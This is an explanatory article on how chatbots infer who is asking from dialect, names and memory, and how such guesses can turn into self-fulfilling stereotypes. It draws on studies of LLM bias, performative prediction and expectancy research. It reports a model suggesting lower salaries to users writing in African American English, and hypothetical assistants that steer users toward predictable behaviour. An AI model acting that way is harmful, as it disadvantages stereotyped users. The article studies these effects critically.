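# When a Model's Guess About Who Is Asking Becomes a Self-Fulfilling Stereotype

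## How a chatbot comes to guess who is asking

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next. Their answers can change with signs of who is asking, such as a first name, a dialect, or a hobby mentioned earlier in the conversation. These changes sometimes help the user, but they can also be based on a stereotype. In that case, the answer might influence what the user sees and does next until the stereotype looks correct.

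Two people with computer science degrees and three years of freelance work have the same job offer from a large technology company in Seattle, and both ask a chatbot what starting salary to request. One writes in standard American English and the other in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many but not all Black Americans speak, as do some people who are not Black. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 salary questions to three language models in both dialects. OLMo-2 7B, a small, fully open model, suggested salaries about 8 percent lower on average for the questions in African American English. With LLaMA-3.1 8B and GPT-5.2, the difference was less than two percent.

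The job, city, education and experience were the same in both versions, and a native speaker of the dialect checked the translations, so the wording changed the salary OLMo-2 predicted. The salary gap alone doesn't show why. The model may have taken the writer for a Black American and associated that group with lower salaries, or the changed grammar may have shifted the prediction without any guess about the writer.

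### Where the cues come in

A cue is anything in a prompt, a conversation history or a stored memory that may signal who the user is. Wording is the hardest cue to avoid because every typed question contains it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) separates the facts people state about themselves from the way they write, and suggests that the way they write may be the more common source of information about identity. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) further distinguishes dialects, which vary with the social background of the people using them, from registers, which vary with the situation. Formal wording can reflect either one, so a formal message may come from an older person or from a teenager writing to a bank.

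A model can guess where someone lives from a single phrase. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", without meaning to reveal where they live. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

A user's name usually reaches the model without the user typing it. The service may already have the name in the account details and add it to the model's input. Topics and earlier turns of the conversation also contain cues, some of them faint. Tonneau and colleagues place conversation histories before a question, and one of these, from a conversation with a Black man, opens by asking whether a 2011 Cadillac Escalade can run on electric power. When people speak to the assistant, their voice is another cue, and *Personalization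 Without Stereotyping* (2026) examines what speech models do with a speaker's age and gender.

Memory is text about a user that an assistant saves or summarizes and reads again in later conversations. The model receives it as more text before the question, so a cue from March can affect an answer in June. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models over time, used summaries of past conversations and questionnaire answers as memory. The paper mentions email archives, browsing history and calendars as richer material an assistant could use.

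An explicit statement of the user's race or gender is the clearest cue a chatbot can get, but probably one of the rarest. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that names and conversation histories often reach a model in real use, while explicit statements of identity are less likely to occur naturally. Experimenters like explicit statements because they leave no doubt about which group the prompt signals, but experiments that rely on them may tell us little about ordinary conversations.

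### Why predicting text ties style to people

A language model estimates the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. The author's identity is useful for making that estimate, so a model can learn to link spelling with nationality during training without an engineer programming the link.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, shows why with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe, and no article carries a byline. A model trained on this encyclopedia has to predict the next statement and nothing else. Yet the best prediction runs through the author:

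p(next statement | text so far) = Σ p(author type | text so far) × p(next statement | author type)

where the sum runs over the three types of author. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that A and B contain ten statements each with no overlap, and that authors pick statements at random. A single statement from A rules out the B authors. An A author produces any given A statement one time in ten, and an author who believes everything produces it one time in twenty, so each further A statement doubles the odds in favour of an A author. After five in a row the odds stand at 32 to 1, and the model should expect a sixth.

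Real writers differ by region, age, schooling and much else, and the same reasoning applies to them. Text that spells "color" without a "u" is more likely to go on to mention dollars. A chatbot writes the reply rather than the user's next line, but replies in the training text also vary with the person they answer. People explain a mortgage differently to a child than to an accountant. Signs of who is asking can therefore help a model predict the reply.

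Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of an author. This caution is right, because the formula defines a good prediction without describing how a network makes one. A network could learn thousands of direct associations between phrases and make much the same predictions without representing the author at all. Researchers disagree mainly about whether chatbots represent the author or rely on such associations, and when they do each.

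What a model learns also depends on whose writing it was trained on. Grieve and colleagues argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which one, and they trace two harms to the choice of training text. If a dialect is scarce in that text, the model will process it less accurately and its speakers will get worse service. The second harm is that the model learns to associate a group with the words that often appear near its name, and outsiders write much of that text. Either could lead a model to give a dialect speaker a lower salary figure. Grieve and colleagues recommend training text that represents a language's dialects more fairly, which should help the model understand those dialects and include more of what their speakers write about themselves. They concede that a balanced collection would still contain racist writing.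 It would also give the model more text from which to learn who writes in which dialect, so a model that understands dialects better may also guess more easily who is asking.

### Implicit personalization, stereotypes and user models

Implicit personalization means that a model changes its answer because of cues about the user that the user did not offer as instructions. "Explain this as you would to a ten-year-old" is an instruction. Childish spelling is a cue. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, who proposed the term, have a stricter process in mind, in which the model first infers the user's background and then tailors the response to it. They put the test in the notation of causal inference. Let B be the background the model infers and Y its response. Implicit personalization occurs if, for some two backgrounds b₀ and b₁,

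P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

where "do" means that an experimenter sets B by hand and leaves everything else alone. The difficulty is that B, if it exists, sits somewhere inside the network, and Jin and colleagues judged it beyond the interpretability methods of the time to find it and set it directly. They change the question instead, rewriting it in the style of another group while keeping its meaning. That is a sensible way round the problem, but it measures the effect of the rewriting. The broader definition suits such experiments better, since it leaves open whether any inference took place.

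The rewritten question and its original form a counterfactual prompt pair, two prompts that differ only in a cue about the user, so that a systematic difference in the answers can be attributed to the cue. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) builds such pairs from whole dialogues on the same topic, where one version has a food, a hobby or a cultural reference in each user turn and the other has none. In any pair, the cue is hard to isolate, because using a dialect also changes the grammar and adding a conversation history also makes the prompt longer.

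A stereotype is a generalization about a group applied to an individual without evidence about that individual. The generalization may be statistically accurate, but it is still a mistake to treat it as knowledge of the person. A chatbot can use stereotypes both to guess a user's group and to decide what to advise. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) opens with an example of the first, in which a man talks to a model about clothing design and the model takes him for a woman. The second occurs when a model correctly identifies a user as a woman and then recommends what it associates with women. Preventing one of these errors does not prevent the other.

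The phrase "user model" covers whatever a system represents about its user, either in stored text or in its activations, the thousands of numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a text. The idea is much older than today's chatbots. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe dialogue systems that asked users for their characteristics, or extracted facts about them from the conversation and kept these in a separate store that a developer could read. A large language model needs no such store, and anything it represents about the user may be spread across its activations.

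Researchers look for this guess in a model's internal activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as the user's presumed gender. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, append the words "I think the gender of this user is" to a conversation and record the activations at that point. They then fit a weight to each of the 5,120 numbers recorded so that the weighted sum separates conversations labelled male from those labelled female. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the model does not necessarily use it when it answers.

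### Wrong, irrelevant and useful guesses

A guess about a user can be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) concerns cases in which the usual link between formal prose and an older author does not hold. The link is often real in everyday writing, so a model would learn it and then mistake the occasional teenager who writes formally for someone older.

Other guesses are correct but irrelevant. If OLMo-2 had correctly identified a Black applicant in the salary case, the lower figure would be no more justified, because the question already contained every legitimate reason to pay more or less. Kearney and colleagues chose their test questions on this principle, and a doctor confirmed that, for each symptom they used, the decision to seek care does not depend on the patient's demographics. If the answers still differ between groups, the difference can't be justified as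 adapting to the user's needs.

Some guesses are right and useful. Jin and colleagues give the example of asking what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests an American, who would mean the brown ball, while someone who writes "colour" more likely means a black and white soccer ball. Most people would welcome a shorter answer that covers only the likelier ball. An American living in London might not, and mentioning both balls would take one more sentence.

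The same attribute can be useful for one question and irrelevant to the next. Where a person lives determines which labour law applies to them, so Tonneau and colleagues state the town in their legal questions. The person's race is irrelevant to those questions. A rule that forbade models to use any information about users would therefore prevent good answers as well as bad ones, while a rule that allowed only accurate guesses would still permit the salary case. People can disagree about whether an answer is useful when it pleases the user but harms others, and Jin and colleagues offer a moral framework for such cases.

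The sorting also gets harder over time. If an assistant wrongly treats a student as weak at mathematics and gives them only easy exercises for a year, the student may end the year weak at mathematics. Someone who checked the assistant's guess then would find it correct.

### The five links

For a stereotype to fulfil itself in this way, five things have to happen in order:

1. A cue about the user is present.
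2. The model infers something about the user from it.
3. The answer changes.
4. The user's behaviour changes in response to the answer.
5. The system reads that behaviour as confirmation of what it had inferred.

An applicant who writes in dialect might receive a lower figure, ask the employer for that amount and get it. Months later, the applicant might mention the salary to the assistant, which saves it and then has a modest salary on record when it answers the next career question. Tonneau and colleagues' experiment bears on the first three links in this chain, but the negotiation and the saved salary are conjecture until someone observes them. The researchers compared the figures and also asked each model to name the writer's race. OLMo-2 never answered "Black" for a question in dialect. It may still have made a guess that its answers didn't show because, as the researchers point out,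 a model's reply to that question is not direct evidence of what it represents internally.

The loop needs all five links, but users can be harmed without all of them. If grammar alone lowers the figure, with no inference about the writer, every dialect speaker who asks may still lose money repeatedly, even though the system has made no guess that their behaviour could confirm. The last link also requires stored evidence. Without memory, a chatbot starts each conversation afresh, so the loop can run only within a single conversation or through later training on users' data. When a guess appears to be confirmed, the user may really have changed, or the system may merely have stopped receiving evidence against it.

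No single kind of study covers the whole chain. Counterfactual prompt pairs connect a cue to a changed answer but don't show what happens in between. Linear probes examine the inference, often in conversations that other models wrote. Audits of deployed assistants can show which cues a product stores and whether they return in later answers. Only trials that follow people over time can observe a change in behaviour, and these may leave out the inference. *Tailored to you*, for example, instructed its models to use the information they had about participants but not to speculate further. Research on recommender systems, which choose videos or products from a user's past clicks, has a longer record on how behaviour feeds back into what a system shows next, though clicks are a much narrower kind of behaviour than conversation. The oldest work on the last two links consists of formal models and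 experiments on people, and does not involve chatbots.

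## What makes an expectation confirm itself

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) named the idea and illustrated it with an invented bank. On a Wednesday in 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, but some depositors hear that it is not and queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, and by the end of the next day this one has failed. Merton writes that a self-fulfilling prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", which then makes the false belief come true. The depositors can cite the collapse as proof that they were right from the start.

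Merton cared more about race than about banks, and his example was white trade unionists in the United States who kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of the unions and most other jobs took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists cited this to support their claim. Merton observed that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black members, which he took as evidence that the exclusion came first.

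The bank story has held up less well as history. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reviews studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, and reports that the banks that failed had differed from the survivors beforehand. A run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals, but it seldom destroyed one. Many of the depositors who feared for their bank were probably right that it was already weak.

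### Fulfilled, confirmed or merely accurate

Biggs separates these cases by asking what would have happened if the belief had been different. Suppose a teacher expects little of a pupil, and the pupil does badly. The expectation fulfilled itself if higher expectations would have led to better teaching and better work. If the pupil would have done just as badly either way, the expectation was merely accurate.

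With a self-confirming belief, unlike both of these, the pupil's ability stays the same. The teacher either rarely calls on them or marks their ambiguous answers as wrong, and so never sees the evidence that would correct the belief. Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because that requires a real change in the pupil.

A bank's prediction that a borrower will default can fulfil itself or go untested, depending on how the bank acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If the bank refuses the loan instead, the applicant hasn't changed, but the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Its records will contain only the applicants it approved, so it keeps its belief without testing it.

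Better evidence can correct a self-confirming belief, but it can't correct a self-fulfilling belief that the evidence already supports.

Some predictions defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils may not graduate and then spend extra resources on them. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. Likewise, an assistant that gave the supposedly weak mathematics student extra teaching instead of easier exercises would tend to defeat its own guess. Whether a guess confirms or defeats itself therefore depends partly on how the assistant acts on it.

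### A belief that grows more certain and more wrong

A system can treat every response from a user as evidence and still grow more confident in a wrong guess. Suppose there are two types of users. Type A wants simple answers and accepts them 90 percent of the time, moving on without asking for more. Type B prefers detail but is often in a hurry, and accepts simple answers 70 percent of the time. An assistant mistakenly assumes that type B users accept simple answers only 30 percent of the time. It starts with a 60 percent probability that a user is type A and gives simple answers, but the user is type B.

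Bayes' rule gives the update after each response:

new odds of A = old odds of A × p(response | A) / p(response | B)

The starting odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. An acceptance multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives 4.5, a probability of 0.82. A second acceptance gives 13.5, or 0.93. A refusal multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so a single refusal outweighs a single acceptance. But this user accepts seven times out of ten. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the expected change per turn in the log-odds of A is

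0.7 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.77 − 0.58 = +0.19

The number is positive, so the belief drifts towards the error. If the assistant had the right rate for type B, 70 percent, the same responses from the same user would give

0.7 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.18 − 0.33 = −0.15

and the belief would drift towards the truth.

| What the user does | Probability of type A if the assistant assumes B accepts 30% | Probability of type A if it has B's true rate, 70% |
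|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accepts once | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Accepts twice | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Refuses the first answer | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Accepts 14 of 20 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The user's real rate of 70 percent is closer to the 90 percent expected of type A than to the 30 percent expected of type B, so type A looks like the better explanation. A less crude stereotype can have the same effect. With the other numbers unchanged, any assumed rate for type B below about 43 percent wrongly shifts the belief toward type A. The problem can arise even if a chatbot doesn't compute these probabilities, as long as it treats the absence of a complaint as a sign that it guessed right and misjudges how often other kinds of user complain.

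So far the user has not changed, which makes this a self-confirming belief. It also depends on the assistant never trying anything else. Suppose type A accepts a detailed answer 40 percent of the time and type B 95 percent, and the assistant knows both rates. Each detailed answer then moves the log-odds by about −0.70 on average. If one answer in four were detailed, the log-odds would drift slowly back towards the truth, by about −0.04 per turn overall.

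Now suppose the user's tastes shift with exposure. Each simple answer closes a tenth of the gap between the user's acceptance rate and type A's 90 percent, so the rate climbs from 70 percent to 83 percent after ten simple answers and 88 percent after twenty. Once the rate passes 81 percent, after eight answers, further simple answers would push even an assistant with the right starting rate for type B towards concluding that the user is type A. By the twentieth answer that conclusion is nearly correct, because the simple answers have made the user behave much like a type A. Only a comparison with how the same person would have behaved after twenty detailed answers could reveal this effect.

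### Predictions that change their own data

Companies don't usually learn about one user at a time. They train a model on many people, deploy it, collect new data and train it again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when deploying the model changes the people it makes predictions about. They call such predictions performative. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise while that model is in use. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it has itself produced:

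θ_stable = the θ that minimizes expected error on D(θ_stable)

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that *that* model would produce:

θ_optimal = the θ that minimizes expected error on D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that can be adapted to users. Let X be +1 for members of one group and −1 for members of another, and let the model predict that a user prefers simple answers with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the groups and ε measures how far the prediction itself moves people. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Before deployment, 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other prefer simple answers. A model fitted to those data has θ = 0.1, and once it is in use the shares move to 63 and 37 percent. Retraining raises θ to 0.13,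 then to about 0.139, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε), about 0.143, with shares of roughly 64 and 36 percent. At that point, new data match the model exactly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in a later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, that the data seen at a stable point do not refute the model, even though another model might have a smaller error.

The optimal θ in this example gives such a model. It is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, which predicts 75 and 25 percent when the actual shares are 67.5 and 32.5 percent. Its probabilities are less accurate than the stable model's, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because its predictions push people towards the extremes, where their choices are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting people as they are) from steering (moving them to where prediction is easier).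 A company that measured only its model's error could unintentionally reward steering.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if people respond to the model weakly enough relative to the curvature of the error function, retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model, so the initial guess has no lasting effect. (Formally, ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how much the data shift per unit of change in θ, γ measures how strongly the error function curves, and β measures how smoothly its gradient varies.) In the coin example, a stereotype with no basis (μ = 0) has a stable value of zero and would fade with retraining, but an exaggeration of a real difference would remain. The theorem assumes that people respond only to the model now in use, so it doesn't cover habits, such as the user's taste for simple answers, which grew with exposure.

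A stable model can also serve a minority badly. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, simulated repeated retraining on synthetic data split 80/20 between a majority and a minority group. The model settled at about 89 percent accuracy for the majority and 54 percent for the minority, little better than chance. Giving more weight in training to the cases with the largest errors brought the two groups to roughly 69 and 67 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 83 to 68 percent.

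### Why good test scores can hide the harm

Hospitals face this problem with models that predict how patients will fare. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

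Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and that under the old policy 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second survived six months. Without radiotherapy, survival with a fast-growing tumour drops to 20 percent. A common measure of a model's performance is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. A hospital that monitored the AUC would conclude that its model had improved, even though one in five patients with fast-growing tumours was dying within six months because they did not get radiotherapy.

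van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in AUC can also accompany benefit, so it isn't safe to read one as a sign of harm. For example, AUC can rise when a hospital that had treated nobody starts to treat patients with good prospects and the treatment helps them. Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal a change when a model predicted 40 percent survival for a group in which 20 percent now survive. It would not show whether a change was for the better. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it has been useless for choosing treatments.

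These theorems cover a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one, but the practical advice is more general. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, and ideally running a trial in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that finds its guesses about users getting more accurate over time has learned little about whether those guesses help users.

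### Stereotypes about identical groups

In the coin example, a false stereotype dies out under retraining. Coate and Loury (1993) show in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* how one can last indefinitely between groups that start out exactly alike. Employers in their model decide whether to give each worker a demanding, better-rewarded job. Only workers who have made an investment that takes effort or money, such as studying hard at school, can do that job well. Employers can't observe the investment, only the worker's group and a noisy test result. The less they expect of a group, the higher the test score they require from its members.

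One version of the model has a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose qualified workers pass 30 percent of the time, unqualified workers fail 70 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. A bad assignment costs an employer twice what a good one earns, so employers assign only workers who have at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified. They believe that 70 percent of the favoured group are qualified, but only 30 percent of the disfavoured group.

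An unclear result then implies an 84 percent chance that a worker from the favoured group is qualified, but only a 50 percent chance for a worker from the disfavoured group, so only the favoured worker gets the job. Becoming qualified therefore raises the chance of getting the job from 30 to 100 percent in the favoured group, but only from zero to 30 percent in the disfavoured group. If the job is worth 1 to every worker and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, 70 percent of the favoured group and 30 percent of the disfavoured group find it worthwhile to qualify. These are the shares employers expected, so what they see in their workforce confirms their beliefs.

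In general, if π is the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified, s(π) the test standard they set in response, b(s) the expected benefit of qualifying under that standard, and G(c) the share of workers whose cost is at most c, then a belief sustains itself when

π = G(b(s(π)))

A stereotype can persist when this equation has more than one solution. Which solution applies to each group then depends on history, not on any difference between the groups. Coate and Loury call such beliefs self-confirming, but in Merton's sense the beliefs are self-fulfilling, because they change how much workers invest.

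No employer in this model can break the pattern alone, even one who understands it. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so they invest according to the standard they expect from employers in general. A single employer with a long relationship to its own staff has a better chance of breaking it. Coate and Loury remark in a footnote that such an employer would experiment with different standards to test its beliefs if it fully understood the situation. An assistant that talks to the same person for months is more like this employer than like the many employers in the main model, and it can run the same kind of experiment by occasionally offering a detailed answer.

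Requiring equal results is a less certain remedy. Coate and Loury study a rule that makes employers give the better job to both groups at the same rate. Sometimes the rule eliminates the stereotype. In other cases, which Coate and Loury call a patronizing equilibrium, employers still expect less of the disfavoured group and meet the rule by lowering the standard for its members. This gives them less reason to qualify and keeps the belief true. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) reports a laboratory test that easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. The model is therefore better evidence that a baseless stereotype can sustain itself than that people will behave as it predicts.

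### Experiments on people

The best-known experiment on whether one person's expectation can change another person is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), which took place at a California elementary school. They gave the pupils an IQ test, told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to bloom, and named about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had in fact picked at random. After a year the named children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. The effect came almost entirely from the two youngest grades, where the gaps were roughly 15 and 10 points, and critics objected that the test was unreliable for children of that age.

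The researchers chose the names at random, so accurate judgment by the teachers cannot explain the result. Later experiments found a modest effect. Biggs cites a meta-analysis in which pupils scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests when researchers had led their teachers, at the start of the school year, to expect more of them. At that effect size, 63 percent of these pupils scored above the control group's median. A sincere expectation may have a larger effect, because teachers who had read about the first experiment may have doubted the researchers' lists.

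Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) studied how one person's expectation affects another's behaviour. In their first experiment, white students at Princeton interviewed Black and white job applicants, who were trained accomplices of the researchers. The interviewers sat further away from the Black applicants, made about 50 percent more speech errors and ended the interviews about a quarter sooner. In the second experiment, all the applicants were white, and trained interviewers treated half of them the way the Black applicants had been treated. Judges who watched only the applicants rated this half as more nervous and less suited to the job. The second experiment matters more because the cold treatment led to poorer interviews from people to whom the stereotype did not apply.

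An expectation can confirm itself even when two people only talk by telephone. Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid (1977) paired 51 men with 51 women for ten-minute calls and gave each man a photograph of an attractive or unattractive woman, supposedly his partner. The women did not know about the photographs. Judges who heard only the women's side of the calls found those whose partners believed them attractive to be friendlier and more sociable. The men had expected this of attractive women, and apparently brought it out by the way they spoke to them.

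*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) followed new cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 branches of a French supermarket chain. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts without regard to their preferences, so which manager a cashier worked under on a given day was close to random. The study measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to gauge how readily a person links North African names with words for incompetence. Psychologists dispute how well such tests predict what an individual will do. The study compared the same cashiers on different days and subtracted any change among majority cashiers, in case biased managers were simply worse managers.

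On days with more biased managers, cashiers of North African or sub-Saharan African origin were absent more often, scanned items more slowly, took longer between customers and were less likely to stay after their shift. The lost working time cost them about 2.5 percent of their pay. The cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks, and they were actually less likely to be sent to do the cleaning. But they were also less likely to remember those managers. Glover and colleagues concluded that biased managers mostly kept their distance and that the cashiers made less effort as a result.

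The chain's overall figures did not reveal any of this, because minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well on average. With unbiased managers, however, minority cashiers served 9 percent more customers than majority cashiers, and the typical minority cashier rose from the 53rd percentile of performance to the 79th. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm had held minority applicants to a higher standard, and that biased management then lowered these stronger recruits' performance to the average.

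Lee Jussim and Kent Harber's 2005 review of 35 years of research on teachers' expectations is the main reason not to generalize too freely from these results. They concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are typically small and more likely to fade over the years than to build up. Teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mostly because the expectations are accurate. Biggs adds that in a large Michigan dataset, teachers expected less of Black and poorer pupils only to the extent that those pupils' earlier results were lower.

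The main exception in the same Michigan data is Black pupils, for whom expectations had a far larger effect, 1.35 standard deviations. Moving from the lowest expectation to the highest raised their predicted grade from C to B+. Jussim and Harber also thought that powerful effects might be concentrated among stigmatized groups. So the average effect can be small even if the effect is large for the people who are most often stereotyped. Biggs also reports that expectations that were too high had more influence than those that were too low, which would make these prophecies helpful on balance in schools.

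How much of this carries over to a chatbot is uncertain. A text-based assistant can give someone shorter answers, easier material or a lower salary figure, though it can't lean away or sound bored. Its responses can alter what the person achieves even if they never sense the expectation behind them. The review's reassuring findings also depend on features of schools. Teachers are accurate largely because they have test scores and months of classwork, whereas an assistant that guesses from a name or a dialect has almost no information about the individual. Pupils also move to a new teacher every year, which may help explain why the effects fade, while an assistant with memory can keep the same notes on a user for as long as the account stays open.

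## What recommender systems show about filter bubbles

A recommender system learns from clicks, but people can only click on what it shows them, so its past recommendations limit what it can learn.

Suppose someone would click on 30 percent of the videos they were shown about either cooking or history, and a recommender shows them 90 cooking videos and 10 history videos. It records 27 clicks on cooking and 3 on history. If it ranks topics by clicks, it will show even more cooking to a person who likes both equally. Dividing the clicks by the number of videos shown would correct this error, but the estimate for history would rest on only ten videos, and a topic that was never shown would have no estimate at all. A prediction that the person dislikes that topic would then be a self-confirming belief because the system would collect no clicks that could contradict it, just as the bank never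 learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Users' activity is also an unreliable sign of what they like. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) finds that the algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm treats their replies as interest and shows them more such posts. No one has yet tested that explanation causally.

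Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated the whole feedback cycle using real film ratings. In each round, their system recommended 100 films to each user, added them to its data with the ratings it had predicted, and refitted itself. Over ten rounds, a measure of how much the recommended films differed from one another fell about 7 percent, from 6.75 to 6.30. The researchers then tried and failed to widen one user's recommendations by changing only that user's ratings, for example by giving high ratings to films unlike those in the user's history. But the simulated users accept every recommendation and give exactly the rating the system predicts, so the system never receives the contrary evidence that real users would sometimes provide.

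### Narrow selection and growing interest

Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* popularized the argument that personalization surrounds people with views like their own and isolates them from conflicting ones. Early tests gave this limited support. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes one study in which a film recommender slightly narrowed what people saw, and another that found no strong evidence of a bubble in Google News.

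*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers. It defines a filter bubble as the narrowed selection that a system shows. In an echo chamber, by its definition, repeated exposure strengthens a user's interest or turns it into growing dislike. Someone with fixed tastes can have a very narrow feed, so a filter bubble doesn't imply an echo chamber.

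In their simulations, a number μ describes the user's interest in an item. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises μ by a small step δ, and a failure to click lowers it by δ. The expected change per showing is therefore

δ × (2 × p(click) − 1)

At μ = 0, the user clicks half the time and the expected change in interest is zero. At μ = 1, the user clicks 73 percent of the time, and with δ = 0.01 interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average. At μ = 3, the click rate is 95 percent and the average rise is about 0.009. When μ is negative, interest falls on average, and it falls faster the further μ is below zero. Even a user who starts out indifferent will eventually drift up or down by chance, which makes further movement in the same direction more likely.

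Jiang and colleagues prove two general results about when a user's interest in an item runs to an extreme. The first requires only that interest has some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling whenever it is below. Interest will then exceed any limit at some point, though it may come back. This is a weak conclusion, since a number that moved up or down on a coin toss, with no reinforcement, would do the same. The second result is closer to what people fear. If single steps are also bounded, and interest far from the threshold moves further away by at least a fixed amount on average, it runs off in one direction for good, and the user ends up clicking on the item almost always or almost never.

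Whether people are like this depends on how exposure affects them. In a simpler version of the model,

μ_next = (1 + k) × μ + b

interest grows without limit if k is positive (unless it starts exactly at the balance point) but settles at −b/k if k lies between −2 and 0. The user in the earlier example, whose acceptance of simple answers closed a tenth of the gap to 90 percent each time, has k = −0.1 and b = 0.09 and settles at 0.9. That user changes a good deal without running to an extreme. The simulations also include items with a negative δ, for which a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but interest in these items keeps drifting back towards zero, so their second result doesn't apply. They offer no measurements of which pattern real people follow.

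### Why exploration slows the drift

If exposure does reinforce interest, the recommender determines how fast that happens. Jiang and colleagues ran several systems for 5,000 rounds, each recommending five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. A system that knew the user's exact current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn them. Under all three, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

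Interests still drifted under random selection, but more slowly than under any other method, because each item appeared in only one round out of twenty on average and so got little reinforcement. When Jiang and colleagues added small errors to the system with exact knowledge, the drift sped up, because the errors led the system to show items that reinforced interest more strongly than the user's initial favourites. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

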